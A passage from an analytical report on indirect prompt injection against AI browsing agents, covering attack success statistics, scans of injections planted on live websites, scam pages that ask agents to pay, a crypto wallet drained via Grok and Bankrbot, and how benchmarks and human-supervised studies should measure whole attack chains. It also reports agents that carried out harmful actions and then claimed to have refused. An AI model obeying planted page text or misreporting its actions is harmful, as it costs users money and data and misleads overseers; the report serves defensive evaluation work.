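*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

This is the limit at the 95% confidence level. When no attack succeeds, it is roughly three divided by the number of scenarios, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

The 2.3% is a limit on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who makes a hundred. Calculating the limit from the 1,290 attempts instead would lower it to about 0.23%, but that would treat the ten attempts at each scenario as independent tests. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards show that they are not independent.

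The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, so the 2.3% limit doesn't apply to a new kind of attack.

The same caution applies to other results of 0%. Reflection reports no successes in 949 runs against the downloadable model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, but every run used the same message template, so the limit applies to little more than that template. The report notes that 0% means only that no successes were observed, and doesn't establish a zero failure rate against other attacks.

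### Why Anthropic's results and BrowseSafe++ can both be right

Both sets of tests include Sonnet 5, so their results can be compared on the same model. The table shows the share of scenarios or tasks in which the attacker succeeded at least once. Anthropic's own tests are those with extended thinking.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 5 | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% |
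| BrowseSafe++, original injections | 1 | None | 2.1% |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 15 | None | 5.9% |
| Anthropic, browser | 10 | None | 7.0% |
| BrowseSafe++, state-changing goals | 64 | None | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, coding | 200 | None | 17.5% |
| Anthropic, computer use | 200 | None | 28.6% |
| BrowseSafe++, all goals | 64 | None | 30.7% |
| BrowseSafe++, answer-only goals | 64 | None | 40.6% |

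The headline figures of 0% and 30.7% aren't directly comparable, because the first is for an agent with auto mode facing ten attempts and the second is for an agent without it facing 64. With safeguards off and attacks that have to change something, the two sources' results are surprisingly close, at 7.0% and 7.9%. Some of this is probably luck, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts all differed. Attacks on GPT-5.5 show a similar pattern, though, succeeding in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and on 28.5% of the state-changing tasks within 64 attempts in BrowseSafe++.

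Most of the remaining difference comes from answer-only attacks, which only try to make the agent give its user a false answer. Auto mode may be less effective against these because one of its two layers blocks dangerous actions, and a false answer doesn't involve one. The other layer, which inspects incoming pages, could still catch the attack. Anthropic doesn't report results for answer-only attacks separately.

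Neither set of results shows how often an automated attacker would succeed against auto mode if it kept rewriting its text for 64 attempts or more. Chen and colleagues did not test auto mode, and Anthropic stopped at ten attempts per scenario in the browser. Rehberger's successes against auto mode in Claude Code suggest that the success rate would be above zero.

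## What attacks have been found on the open web?

Attack success rates don't measure how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use, or whether anyone has been harmed. The published evidence is of three kinds: text that researchers have found on live pages, demonstrations in which researchers attack a product themselves, and confirmed harm to users. News coverage tends to conflate them. Demonstrations are common, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four within ten days in July. Researchers have also found plenty of planted text, though most of it is crude and much of it isn't meant for browsing agents. Confirmed cases of harm are much harder to find.

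### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most careful count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026), which searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search used 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on telling an AI system to disregard its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then separated real instructions to an AI from other matches, such as text in articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

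That is about eight pages in a million, while the earlier calculation about false alarms assumed a rate about twelve times higher, with one malicious page in 10,000. At the lower rate, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1.35% would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every page with an injection. The figure for a real product could be quite different, because agents don't visit a random sample of the web.

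The number of hosts is probably a better guide to how many people are doing this, because one site owner can put the same line on thousands of pages. Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings. Only 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, the route that Brave's researchers used against Comet. Common Crawl has little social media content, so it may miss many of these.

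### What the injections were for

To study the aims of the injections, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table covers all 15,387 injections. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
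| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues don't count jokes separately, but the most common injection they found is a request for random numbers, and another, which appears 1,463 times on two hosts, is a request for a story. They class requests that spoil the output as offensive. They also find that the main targets are crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk, so many site owners may regard such requests as self-defence. An agent that obeyed one would give its user a useless answer but do little other harm.

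About 1% of the injections in the collection were more dangerous. Of these, 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Another 13 were meant to extract data: nine targeted the AI's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets.

Even a defensive injection can hurt a browsing agent's user. For example, some job application forms include a request that only an AI would follow, to catch applicants who use one. An applicant whose agent follows the request may lose an interview.

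Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the metadata that a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers or include them in the DOM, so an agent that works from the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot doesn't receive them.

The team also tested whether the injections work by giving 100 of them to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Closed-source models did so in 5 of 800 runs, and small open models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. In six cases, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. These rates cover summaries only, and some are low because the model failed on a long page before producing usable output.

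The paper reports that 99% of the injections openly tried to replace the AI's task. The figure is this high largely because the researchers searched for phrases that do this. A good pretext, like the extra form fields in the AgentBait tests, contains no such phrase, so the search would have missed it. The search would also have missed text inside images and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound on explicit injections, and it is very little help in estimating how common social engineering is.

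### Google's scan

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings the same month. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, self-promotion, guidance on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One site lured AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

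Google found a small number of injections that tried to steal data or delete the user's files. They looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 injections to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. An increase is plausible, but the percentage is hard to use without the counts.

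### What Unit 42's 85.2% counts

Security vendors describe a more dangerous web. They sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious, and their reports tend to end with a list of products. Their examples are still useful because anyone can check what a page contains, but their percentages call for more caution.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers were using indirect injection on live websites. It sorted the injections it had detected by how they were worded to get around a model's safeguards, and labelled 85.2% of them as social engineering. Some accounts have wrongly presented this figure as a share of successful attacks. Unit 42 says it has limited visibility into which techniques succeed, and it doesn't say how many pages or injections the percentage is based on.

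Unit 42 applies the label very broadly. All 12 of its example cases carry it, including a hidden line on a personal website that tells AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 also counts crude claims of authority, such as telling the model that it is in "developer mode". Under the definitions used here, many of these are open commands. Unit 42's 85.2% and the 99% from Khodayari and colleagues may well describe much the same kind of text, even though the figures sound contradictory. The 85.2% therefore gives little support to OpenAI's claim that attackers are turning from commands to pretexts.

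Unit 42 rates an injection's severity by what the attacker requests, so a one-line request to delete a database counts as critical even if it is unlikely to work. The most common aim it recorded, at 28.6%, was only to make the AI produce irrelevant output. Data destruction made up 14.2% of aims and unauthorised transactions 6.2%.

Some of the pages seem to be the work of criminals. One advertised "military" glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this fooling an ad-checking system in real use. Other pages told agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint, another vendor, found similar examples by searching for the same sort of phrases, and published them in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

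### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (summer 2026) examines two campaigns but doesn't estimate how common such campaigns are. The first used a web page that posed as documentation for programming software. Its owner filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, either by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a specified wallet.

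The pretext is plausible because an agent working on a programming task might well need a licence. The page also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of those sites is the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list, so the two companies' findings overlap.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it on the page with 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

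The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to get models to treat the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake site as official when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

Zscaler ran these tests on its own agent in a sandbox with no real money. The results show that the pages could work on some agents with access to payments, but Zscaler overstates them by calling them "measurable real-world impact".

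### Known losses

Brief searches of the web and the news up to early December 2026 turned up no confirmed case of a browsing agent's user losing money, data or an account because of text on a web page. This doesn't prove that there are none.

The wallet in the licence-key scam had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none were for the amount the page requested, so they are not evidence of a victim. Zscaler suspects that the money came from earlier scams.

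The OECD's monitor separates AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its entry *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes a flaw in Atlas as a hazard because the underlying news report mentioned no harm.

Prompt injection has caused at least one substantial loss outside web browsing. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so some details may be wrong. Although the attacker used a social media post instead of a web page, the case shows that people will use prompt injection to steal when an agent controls something valuable and acts on messages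 from strangers.

Commercial manipulation is better documented. Microsoft caught 31 companies from 14 industries trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Nobody knows how many people received worse advice as a result.

### Why there are so few known victims

In November 2025, OpenAI said it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". That statement is a year old, and many more agents now hold their users' logins. Demonstrations often succeed, so the lack of known victims still needs explaining.

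One likely reason is that few agents have been worth attacking. Google says that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Most injections on the web fit this explanation because they are written for crawlers and scrapers, which have no access to a bank account. The Grok theft fits too, because those agents had a wallet. This explanation gets weaker as people give agents more access.

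Ordinary fraud is also easier than indirect injection, because criminals already know how to run phishing sites and people keep falling for them. Google makes a similar point about effort and benefit, and notes that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult. However, the licence-key page shows that a scammer can add hidden text for agents to a page that already targets people, with almost no extra work. The ease of ordinary fraud therefore better explains why criminals haven't developed sophisticated injections than why they haven't tried simple ones.

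Defences help against simple injections, although in the BrowseSafe++ tests, injections from live sites worked on most models once rewritten. Good defences may deter criminals, but they don't explain why so few seem to have tried to improve their attacks.

Attacks may also be succeeding without anyone noticing. ShadowLeak left no trace on the user's screen or the employer's network. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the sums on their pages small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Someone who finds an unexplained $3 charge may blame a stolen card number rather than the agent. Scans of the public web also miss private email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

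There is some evidence against hidden victims in the licence-key scam. Ethereum records every payment publicly, so if agents had been sending 0.0012 ether to the scam's wallet, those payments would be visible, unlike card payments. The companies that run agents are best placed to find hidden victims because they have records of what their agents did. OpenAI said in the same November 2025 statement that its monitors look for attacks on its users, but it gave no figures.

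The shortage of valuable targets and the ease of ordinary fraud probably explain most of the gap. Undetected harm is most plausible where the loss is small or the user has nothing to notice, as with a biased recommendation. Thousands of emptied bank accounts would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nothing on that scale has happened. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now use their own AI agents to carry them out.

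## What would an evaluation of whole attack chains need to cover?

Each published test covers part of an attack chain. Scans of the web count planted text that perhaps no agent has read, Anthropic's browser test starts when the agent encounters the attack, and some studies of confirmation requests start with the request already on the screen. Multiplying their results doesn't give the risk for any real product, because they used different agents, attacks and people. A full evaluation would follow the same attacks through one product, from the web page to the resulting harm, with a person in charge of the agent.

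### What five existing tests measure

AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the oldest of five well-known benchmarks. Each scenario pairs a user's task with planted instructions for a different task. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a version that anyone can install and run.

Two benchmarks use working copies of websites. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested browsing agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) added a desktop computer, so that a comment on a forum could lead an agent to delete or leak the user's files.

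*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors without running an agent. It contains 991 malicious texts and 2,707 harmless ones from the same kinds of place, such as comments and emails. Some detectors did fairly well on malicious texts with explicit instructions, but they largely missed the 390 that had none.

The largest of the five is DTap-Bench, with 3,876 attack tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds it from simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and some of the attacks spread across several services. In one, separate entries ask the agent to change the user's emergency contact and to pay a deposit to that contact. Each request looks harmless alone, but together they send the user's money to the attacker.

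| Test | What the agent works with | What the test counts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking | Attacker's task completed; user's task completed |
| WASP | Copies of two websites | Agent diverted; attacker's goal reached; user's task completed |
| RedTeamCUA | A desktop computer and copies of three web services | Attack attempted; attack completed; user's task completed |
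| WAInjectBench | No agent, only detectors | Malicious and harmless items flagged |
| DTap-Bench | Over 50 simulated services | Harm visible in the service afterwards; ordinary tasks completed |

In their standard form, all five use attack text that the researchers fixed in advance, and none puts a person in charge of the agent. Other tests fill some of these gaps. For example, BrowseSafe++ has an adaptive attacker and a clean copy of every page, and the Gray Swan competition scored concealment.

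### Why each stage needs its own count

WASP is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows more clearly than any later test why a final success rate isn't enough. Its attackers could write only where ordinary users of the site could post, and they had 21 concrete goals, such as deleting a project or changing the email address on an account. A language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent, and ordinary software then checked whether the attacker had reached the goal.

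Agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its setup, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence". The agents often started on the attacker's goal, then clicked the wrong thing or went back to the user's task. They also did poorly without an attack, completing 2% to 21% of a set of standard tasks on the same two sites.

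In one setup, which used OpenAI's training to give web content the lowest priority, no attacker reached a goal against GPT-4o mini in 84 cases. But the attacks diverted the agent in 54% of the cases, and it finished only 30% of its users' tasks. An evaluation that counted only the attackers' completed goals would miss both problems.

Liao and colleagues later showed how outcomes changed as agents became more competent, by running 50 tasks from start to finish and sorting the outcomes by hand. The table gives the results for four of the agents.

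| Agent | Never reached the planted text | Ignored it | Recognised it as an attack | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with every request approved | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Attacks succeeded on half of the 50 tasks against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but the other attacks failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never recognised an attack, and mostly escaped because it got lost or botched the job. Opus 4.6 never got lost and recognised half of the attacks. Opus 4.5, released between the two, was competent but rarely recognised attacks, and it had the highest attack success rate. The tasks were the ones on which attacks had worked best in earlier runs, so all of these rates are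 higher than a representative sample would give.

### What the US government advises

The most specific official advice is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The document, last updated in December 2025, draws four lessons from experiments with AgentDojo and a Claude model from 2024.

An evaluation would need to adapt its attacks to the system under test. Against one model, AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases. American and British government testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the rise didn't come only from fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which the testers had not used when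 writing them.

CAISI also advises repeating attacks, because the same agent may respond differently to the same text. Across five attack tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each task as well as the average. Finally, CAISI advises continuing to improve shared tests. Its staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added tasks in which the agent runs a stranger's program, leaks files in bulk or sends phishing emails to the user's contacts.

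This advice is useful, but it isn't a test that a company can pass or fail. In January 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited evidence that could help CAISI develop measurement methods and technical guidelines for agent security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, sets out common terms for attacks and defences, which NIST intends as a basis for later standards and practice guides.

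### Which attacks to include

A test should include both open commands and plausible deception, and report results for each separately. WASP and RedTeamCUA both used messages with emphatic claims of importance, the kind of text models have since learned to resist. WAInjectBench suggests that detectors also miss plausible deception more often than open commands. A test should also include a version of each page that makes the same request without persuasion, since agents in the AgentBait experiments often complied with that too. Without this version, it is impossible to tell whether a defence should look for manipulation or for unsafe requests.

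Small changes to the page can matter as much as the type of attack. Korgul and colleagues found that changes to the interface or context could double an attack's success rate. Testers should therefore try several versions of each page.

The tasks should take several steps and cross from one site to another, because serious attacks do. The theft of the login code through Comet involved Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, so a test confined to Reddit would have missed it. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific. They also found that attacks succeeded most often through a chat service, possibly because the agent trusted a direct message more than a forum post. The test should therefore include both vague and precise requests, and both public and private channels.

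An evaluation should include both full runs, where the agent has to find the page with the planted text, and runs that start on that page. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all 50 of the selected tasks when the agent started on the page, but in only half when it had to find its own way there. Full runs are closer to what users face today, while runs that start on the page give early warning of what will happen when agents navigate more reliably.

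Finally, the attacker should be able to revise the attack within limits that the testers state in advance. These should include how many attempts the attacker gets, how long the attacker may work, whether the attacker can see the agent's reasoning, and whether failed attempts come back with an explanation. A result such as "attacks succeeded in 5% of scenarios" could be excellent or terrible depending on those details. Testers should also hide some tasks from the attacker until the end, as in CAISI's exercise, to check whether an attack works beyond the cases it was written for.

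### What to run them on

Results from testing the bare model can differ widely from results for the product people use, which adds filters, site limits and confirmation requests. Results also depend on how the product reads a page. Chen and colleagues, who built BrowseSafe++, point out that converting a page from HTML to another format can remove or alter an injection. Testers who feed the model their own version of a page may therefore test an attack that the product would never pass to the model, or miss one that it would.

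Testing a finished product is harder than testing a model because the company can change the product at any time and outsiders may have to operate it by hand. Wang and colleagues had to do so with Comet and Atlas, and could run each only three times per pairing of pages. Companies could help by giving independent testers an automated way to run the real product and a version that stays fixed during the test. Runs with the safeguards off are still useful because they show how much protection each layer provides.

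Every page with an attack needs a clean copy that is identical except for the attack. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, so a detector that flagged every instruction would catch every attack but also flag many harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at spotting injections in BrowseSafe++, still flagged about 14% of the clean pages. Clean copies also reveal harm that no attacker caused. If an agent gives a card number to 10% of the clean forms and 12% of the malicious ones, the planted text accounts for very little of the problem.

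Testers should record how often the agent completes the user's task on the clean pages, and again under attack. The first figure shows how much the defences impair ordinary use, and the second shows whether the agent avoids harm by abandoning the task. Improving security can reduce performance. In Liao and colleagues' tests, having agents read the accessibility tree lowered attack success but could also make them worse at their tasks.

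### What to count as harm

The best evidence of harm is the outcome in the affected accounts and systems, such as whether the email left the mailbox, the money moved or the attacker's server received the data. The agent's reply is a poor substitute. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then replied that they refused to do it, so a tester who read only the reply would have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

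Attacks that change only the agent's answer leave the accounts unchanged, so an evaluation needs to check the answer separately, for example, whether it contains a scammer's phone number or recommends the attacker's shop.

Harms also differ in size and in who bears them, so an average that gives equal weight to a rude comment and an emptied bank account isn't very useful. *Who Pays the Price?* criticises existing benchmarks for concentrating on whether an injection works and neglecting how unequally the same exploit can affect different parties. For instance, a planted review that steers agents to one hotel may cost a rival hotel much more than it costs each guest. The simplest remedy is to report results by type of harm, along with the largest loss that the product's limits would allow.

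The test should also establish whether the user could have noticed the attack, and when. A confirmation request that names the attacker's account gives the user a chance to prevent the harm. A final report that discloses what happened comes too late for prevention, but can still help the user limit the damage. The Gray Swan competition's automated scoring of concealment is a sensible start, but a response can mention an odd step so deep in the text that nearly all readers miss it, so measuring what users notice requires human participants.

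### Two imaginary users

Liao and colleagues tested Operator on all 864 of their examples. Because Operator can pause for approval, they calculated the attack success rate for two hypothetical users. Attacks succeeded on 7.6% of examples if the user stopped every attack that triggered a check, and on 30.9% if the user approved everything.

Real users fall somewhere between. Suppose they approve a share *q* of the harmful requests, and each attack triggers at most one. The success rate is then roughly:

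7.6% + *q* × (30.9% − 7.6%)

An approval rate of 24%, the lowest in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, gives about 13%. A rate of 86%, roughly that of Anthropic's testers, gives about 28%. The same product looks about twice as dangerous with the second group as with the first, so a test that leaves people out can't establish how safe it is.

Even the bounds hold only for users who do nothing except answer requests. A user who watches the screen might stop an attack that triggers no check, which would bring the rate below 7.6%. Another user might react to a warning by finishing the dangerous step by hand.

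Counting interruptions isn't a good substitute either. In the 50 selected tasks, a check interrupted Operator 33 times. Attacks succeeded five times with the checks and 21 times without them, so the checks prevented only about 16 successes. In many of the interrupted runs, the attack would have failed anyway.

### A study with people in charge

A better test would have people supervise the real product on realistic tasks, using the accounts of an invented person. Each participant would get a simulated mailbox, calendar, shopping account and bank balance, and a list of errands such as booking a train, answering an invitation or paying a bill. The researchers would tell participants that the study was about how people work with a browsing agent, without mentioning attacks.

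Attacks would have to be rare, because participants soon start looking for them if half of the tasks contain one. The evaluation could include one attack in every 20 tasks, placed at random, and spread the tasks over several days. That would still be far more attacks than most users meet, but it would give participants time to get into the habit of approving requests. Each task would also have a harmless version, and participants would be randomly assigned one of the two.

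The study needs two comparison groups. In one, people would do the same tasks without an agent, to show whether they are easier to deceive when an agent relays the message. In the other, the agent would work unsupervised, with every request approved automatically, to show how much the supervisors contribute.

If only 4% of attacks on a live agent get as far as a confirmation request, 1,000 participants would produce only about 40 decisions on whether to approve one. Researchers could instead record runs in which the attack got that far and have the agent replay them up to the request. With 400 participants each facing one harmful request, they could estimate an approval rate near 50% to within about five percentage points. They would also need to test a smaller group with a live agent to check whether people behave the same way when they can interrupt or redirect it at any moment.

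For each task, the study would record:

- whether a request appeared, what it showed, and whether the participant opened the details
- how long the participant took, and whether they approved, refused or took over by hand
- how many requests they had already answered
- whether they stopped the agent at any other time, and why
- whether they noticed the harm afterwards, how soon, and whether they tried to undo it
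- the same behaviour on the harmless version, including refusals of legitimate requests

Questions about what they noticed should wait until the last task is over, because asking earlier would give the purpose away.

Participants also need something to lose, which Anthropic's testers did not have. A bonus that shrinks when the invented person loses money would help, though it could make participants more careful than they are at home. Running the study with and without the bonus would show how much it changes their behavior.

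An ethics committee should approve the study first, because participants won't know its real purpose. The software should block participants' real accounts and passwords, and the simulated sites should have no connection to the internet, so that a successful attack can't cause harm outside the study. The pretexts should avoid subjects that could cause real distress, such as a medical diagnosis or a relative in trouble. Participants should be free to leave at any time without losing their basic pay. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the deception and the reason for it, pay everyone the full bonus whatever they approved, and let people withdraw their data. They should also tell participants that missing the attack is common, since people who fall for a scam often blame themselves.

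### The same final rate with different weaknesses

The counts in this example are invented. Two products each read 10,000 pages with planted text, and the testers count how many attacks survive each stage. Each percentage is a share of the count in the row above.

| Stage | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the planted text | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent starts to follow it | 500 (5%) | 4,000 (40%) |
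| Agent attempts the harmful action | 400 (80%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Automated safeguards let it through | 320 (80%) | 400 (20%) |
| User approves it or is never asked | 250 (78%) | 250 (63%) |
| Harm occurs | 200 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Final report shows no sign of it | 50 (25%) | 180 (90%) |

Attacks succeed on 2% of the pages each product reads. Product A relies on a model that is hard to mislead and has few other safeguards, while product B has strong safeguards around a model that is easy to mislead and somewhat error-prone. B's users also learn of the harm much less often, so the same number of attacks would probably do more damage in B.

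The counts indicate how each product might fail in future. In the next table, only one stage's percentage changes at a time.

| Change | Harm with A | Harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| An attacker finds a way round the automated safeguards | 2.5% | 10% |
| A new pretext misleads the model every time | 40% | 5% |
| The model stops bungling the attacker's steps | 2.5% | 4% |

Product A's makers should limit what a misled agent can do. Product B's makers should train the model to resist being misled and make its reports more honest. They should also be wary of their next upgrade, because a more capable model could double the harm without being any easier to mislead. In practice, the stages affect each other. A pretext good enough to mislead the model every time would probably also get past more filters and users, so these figures are more likely too low than too high.

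The table starts with pages read because a laboratory can't measure how often agents come across planted text in ordinary use. Only the companies' own records could show that. Filling in the later rows takes many runs. A test with 200 pages might end with four cases of harm, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5% and would reveal almost nothing about what users approve.

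### What to publish and what to hold back

A report should identify the product, model, date and settings, and give the counts at every stage alongside those for harmless pages. It should define success, state the attacker's budget and knowledge, and explain who or what judged each result and how often that judge was wrong. It should also account for missing runs. In the table of outcomes, the result for Claude Opus 4.5 has a denominator of 46, while most of the others have 50, and a reader needs to know whether the missing runs crashed or were safe. The report should also say who paid for the test and whether the company had seen the attacks before.

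A published evaluation should leave out the working text of attacks that still succeed against products in use, and anything that identifies participants or the owners of private pages. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues replaced names, addresses and brands on the real pages, and people checked about a tenth of the results.

The Gray Swan competition offers a reasonable model for sharing attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released the test environments and scoring software but withheld most of the attack text. They published 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model, that had not worked on any closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. Outside researchers can ask to have a model tested on that set. Companies should also get time to respond before publication, as the developers of the frameworks in the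 AgentBait study did.

### Cost, ageing and misuse

Whole-chain testing is expensive. DTap-Bench took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in AI model usage charges, and it doesn't include human supervisors. Few universities could repeat that for every new product. But most of the expense is in building the simulated services, which others can then reuse. CAISI's staff needed only several days to repair and extend AgentDojo. Testers can also save money by running the automated stages on thousands of pages and the study with people on a small sample of the attacks that get through. Given the cost, it is more reasonable to expect all of this from companies that sell agents with access to people's bank accounts than from outsiders.

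The second objection is that the results go out of date almost at once. Claude Opus 4.6 already has several successors, and OpenAI shut down Atlas within a year of its launch. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that fixed security tests go out of date even faster than tests of ability, and they hope to update theirs every quarter. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that evaluations have to keep changing and recommends competitions for finding new attacks.

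The simulated bank, the users' tasks and the definition of harm can stay useful for years, but the attack text becomes outdated much sooner. A sensible evaluation would include a fixed set of attacks, to compare results across years, and a new set for each round. If a product improves on the old attacks but not on the new ones, its developers have probably trained it on the test. Findings about people may stay valid even longer, since people were clicking through warnings long before browsing agents existed.

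The objection about misuse is partly right. A collection of attacks that work on current products would save criminals a lot of effort, and the attacks most useful for testing are also the most useful for stealing. But if the attacks are withheld, outsiders can't check whether they were any good. Evtimov and colleagues published their attacks in full, after complaining that the major companies' private benchmarks made results impossible to reproduce. Publishing was easier to justify in their case because the attacks were simple text and the targeted agents could rarely complete the attacker's task. For attacks that work today, independent institutes with access to the full set can check their quality. The risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding the counts, which would help a buyer choose between products A and B but be of little use to a thief.
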